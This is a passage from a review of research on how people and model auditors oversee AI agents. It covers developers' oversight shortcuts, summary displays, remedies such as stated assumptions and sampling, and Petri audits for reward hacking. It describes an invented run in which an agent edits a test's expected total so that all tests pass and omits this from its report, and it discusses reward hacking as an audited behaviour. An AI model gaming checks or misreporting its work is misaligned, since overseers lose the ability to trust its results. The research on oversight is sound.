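Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People build this up as they do a task themselves, but someone who returns to a finished run has to rebuild it from whatever the display shows. One participant described mentally drifting away while the agent worked, then wondering what had happened.

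A reader with a poor summary can fail at any of these stages. In the aquarium task, some people never noticed that the agent had estimated a price, and others noticed but could not work out the correct price.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The acceptance rate for wrong answers measures this, and in the third study that rate was 11 of 24 with both displays. The acceptance rate for right answers is also needed, because a reviewer who rejected everything would never over-rely on the system but would be useless.

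Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. If an agent is right in 99 of 100 runs, a manager who approves every run without reading anything will also be right 99 times. The manager will get almost no sign that checking was needed until the agent makes a mistake, which could be deleting customer data.

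### Developers' rules of thumb

People who oversee AI systems at work also have deadlines. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, wrote standing instructions, worked out a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small pieces finish quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which was the form of oversight they talked about most.

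Developers reviewed code more carefully for some jobs than for others. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers found an agent's code slower to understand than their own, and when they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else.

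Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used to save time. The right-hand column shows how each could fail in the invented invoice run, where the agent broke its instructions by changing a test.

| Rule of thumb | How it could fail in the invoice run |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The plan was to fix the invoice code, and did not mention changing the test |
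| If the tests pass, the code is correct | All 48 tests passed because the agent had changed the expected total |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | The forbidden edit changed one number, and the closing message sounded plausible |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A developer who didn't know the rounding rules might accept the new total |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often departed from their plans, which is an independent reason to doubt the first rule. Some developers knew the weakness of the second rule. One argued that people could stop reading agents' code if they took full responsibility for the tests, but this works only if the agent can't edit the tests.

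Following the third rule often meant comparing one part of the agent's account with another. One developer described checking that the agent's actions matched its stated reasons, then reading its summary of the changes. This can reveal a contradiction, but a consistent account can still be wrong. Another developer asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change. This may well help, but the diagram is another summary by the system under review.

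When a subject was unfamiliar, one developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if their reports agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the reports are right, but the studies of judge models found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Another developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it all "looked legit".

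Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for small, reversible tasks, where a full review could take longer than the work, but it is a much weaker defence for a database migration. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because developers could describe only their habits and the problems they had noticed. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and skipping live monitoring is riskier when a run lasts days.

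### The right number by the wrong method

Checking the final result more carefully would not always help. For a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary scientific analyses. Passi also co-wrote the developer study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

One task used videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed an automatic check. When the team reviewed the agent's work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

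Suppose ten flies in a video move at an average of 12 millimetres a second, and one of them moves at exactly that speed. An agent that measures only that fly will report the right average. If the average in the next video is still 12 but the agent picks a fly moving at 20, its answer will be badly wrong. A summary that gave only the average would be accurate for the first video, but it would not show that the agent had measured a single fly and that its method should not be reused.

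This after-the-fact audit worked because the team examined the method. Such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute takes almost half an hour.

Live monitoring could catch a mistake earlier, if the overseer knows what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These should alternate, so a glance at the plot shows whether the data still resemble a walking fly. Checking the plot is far easier than reading a scrolling list of tool calls.

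Even this check can miss numbering errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The code will still run without errors and the plot will look plausible, so an overseer would need to check the frame numbers separately. The laboratory examined runs only after they finished, so the example shows what someone could usefully monitor but doesn't show how well people do it in practice.

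The team also debated steering, which means shaping the agent's work in advance. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the output, which left it free to choose a bad method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code, and could specify so much of the solution that success would be weak evidence of the agent's own ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but used more tokens.

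In everyday oversight, unlike in testing, there is no harm in telling the agent which method to use. An instruction to "calculate each fly's average first" guides the agent and gives the reader a specific point to check in the summary. But writing such instructions takes time, and a scientist who has to spell out every step gains little from using an agent.

Passi and Singh's cases come from one laboratory and provide no error rates, but they show why the person reading the summary needs expertise in the task. Passi and Singh also argue that employers must give overseers enough time and the authority to stop or rerun work. Otherwise, an overseer may take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

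### Liking a summary and understanding the agent

Studies of explanations often ask people which version they prefer, because preference is easy to measure. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared written summaries with short videos of an agent's behaviour. The agents had learned by trial and error to do tasks in small grid worlds, such as unlocking a door or avoiding moving obstacles.

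A program first turned what the agent saw and did at each step into sentences. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, then read the records of 50 attempts and wrote ten summaries. The researchers converted the summaries into embeddings and averaged them. They had noticed that summaries close to the average were more general and those further away were more specific, so they chose one from the middle, the fifth closest.

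In the user study of 200 people, 75.5% preferred the text to the video. Participants also identified agents from their summaries at least as well with text. People can prefer a summary that misleads them, so the preference result doesn't show that they understood the agents. The identification task does measure understanding, but only of a limited kind. A reader might recognise a short-sighted agent because the summary mentions wandering, without being able to predict when the agent will fail.

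Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested understanding more directly. They studied teams of agents that act separately, such as rescue robots that each see only part of the scene. Their summary is a diagram of completed tasks, each labelled with the agents that did it, with arrows showing the order of the tasks. If the records don't show which of two tasks came first, the diagram leaves them unconnected.

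The researchers prove that the diagram never contradicts the order in which an agent did its tasks, and that it contains every agent's full sequence. A separate program answers questions in words. An answer might be that task A must be finished before task C and that task B "may" need to be. Here "may" means specifically that the records do not establish whether B came before C.

In two user studies, people answered significantly more questions correctly with these summaries and explanations, and rated them higher for understanding and satisfaction. The correct answers are much better evidence than the ratings. However, the main summary was a diagram, so the result doesn't show that prose would work as well. The questions were also about what the agents did and when, whereas an overseer of a coding agent has to judge whether an action was acceptable, which is harder to show in a diagram or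 to mark as right or wrong.

Unlike those two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to find errors in a summary. The most popular of the condensed displays led to an interface that people used more confidently, but they were no better at catching wrong answers.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Source links have the most practical support but the least evidence that they help. Participants in the third study liked being able to jump from a requirement to the log or the original website. But people who used the citation display, which relied heavily on links, correctly judged only about half of the wrong answers. Links also lead to the sources the agent chose, and one participant pointed out that a reader who checks only the cited pages never learns what other sources would have shown. Links probably save time for someone who has already decided to check a claim,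 but there is little evidence that they make people check more.

Stated assumptions look more promising because they can reveal something the reader did not think to ask about. Participants in the second study praised them, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, participants caught no additional wrong answers when the interface included assumptions, although each task had only one accepted answer. Several participants expected assumptions to be more useful in daily work, where the right choice depends on what the user wants.

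In the invoice run, the most useful line in the summary might be "The agent assumed that the expected total in the test was wrong." But an agent that leaves the edit out of its closing message may leave out the assumption too. The researchers wrote their lists by hand, and nobody knows how well a model would write them. Some participants sensibly became suspicious when a list was short or empty.

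Highlighting the system's decisions helps people find details. All the participants in the third study used the highlights, and one found them especially helpful after struggling to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot in the standard display. The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph and Transect also direct attention to parts of a log, but their developers have not reported whether people catch more errors with them. Highlights can also draw attention away from the rest of the log, so if the software highlights the rounding change and misses the test edit, the reader may be worse off than with a plain log.

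Forced sampling would require overseers to open some passages before they could approve a run. None of these studies tested it. It is a type of cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think before they accept an AI system's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention cognitive forcing functions only as an idea for future work.

If one of the 59 actions in a run was a forbidden edit, a reviewer who opened five at random would have only about an 8% chance of seeing it. For a single run, it might be better to open every deletion and every edit to a test, and to keep random checks for comparing many runs. Busy overseers might still click through the passages without reading them. An employer could test for this by adding runs with known faults to the review queue and counting how many its overseers catch.

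### When the reader is another model

Companies increasingly use models to audit other models, so the reader of a transcript may be a model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such auditors work better when given extra material. It used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation to try to bring out a particular behaviour in a target model. Judge models then score the result from 1 to 10. The auditors used what they read to design tests and did not have to describe past runs, so the study is only indirect evidence of how models read summaries.

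The clearest results were for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. The researchers paired each of two auditor models with each of two target models and ran about 20 audits per pair in each condition. When auditors could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. One possible explanation is that the auditors learned from the transcripts.

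But the auditors had also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the test the transcripts came from. When Slater and colleagues supplied only this abstract, most of the increase remained. When they described reward hacking in different terms, the transcripts no longer had a clear effect. The abstract's short description of the behaviour had apparently influenced the auditors more than the transcripts had.

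Giving auditors a real codebase as inspiration had the opposite effect, lowering the reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, harmful compliance and sycophancy. An overseer comparing two audits should therefore check what material each auditor was given, because a difference in scores may come from that material rather than the model under test.

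Slater and colleagues tried only one simple way of presenting transcripts, and a better one might help. Still, the result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models often misdescribe the key decision in a coding session even when given the right passage.

A company can easily test whether a model reader uses the log by running it with the log, without the log, and with a log from a different run, then comparing its answers. If the answers barely change, the model is relying on something other than the log.
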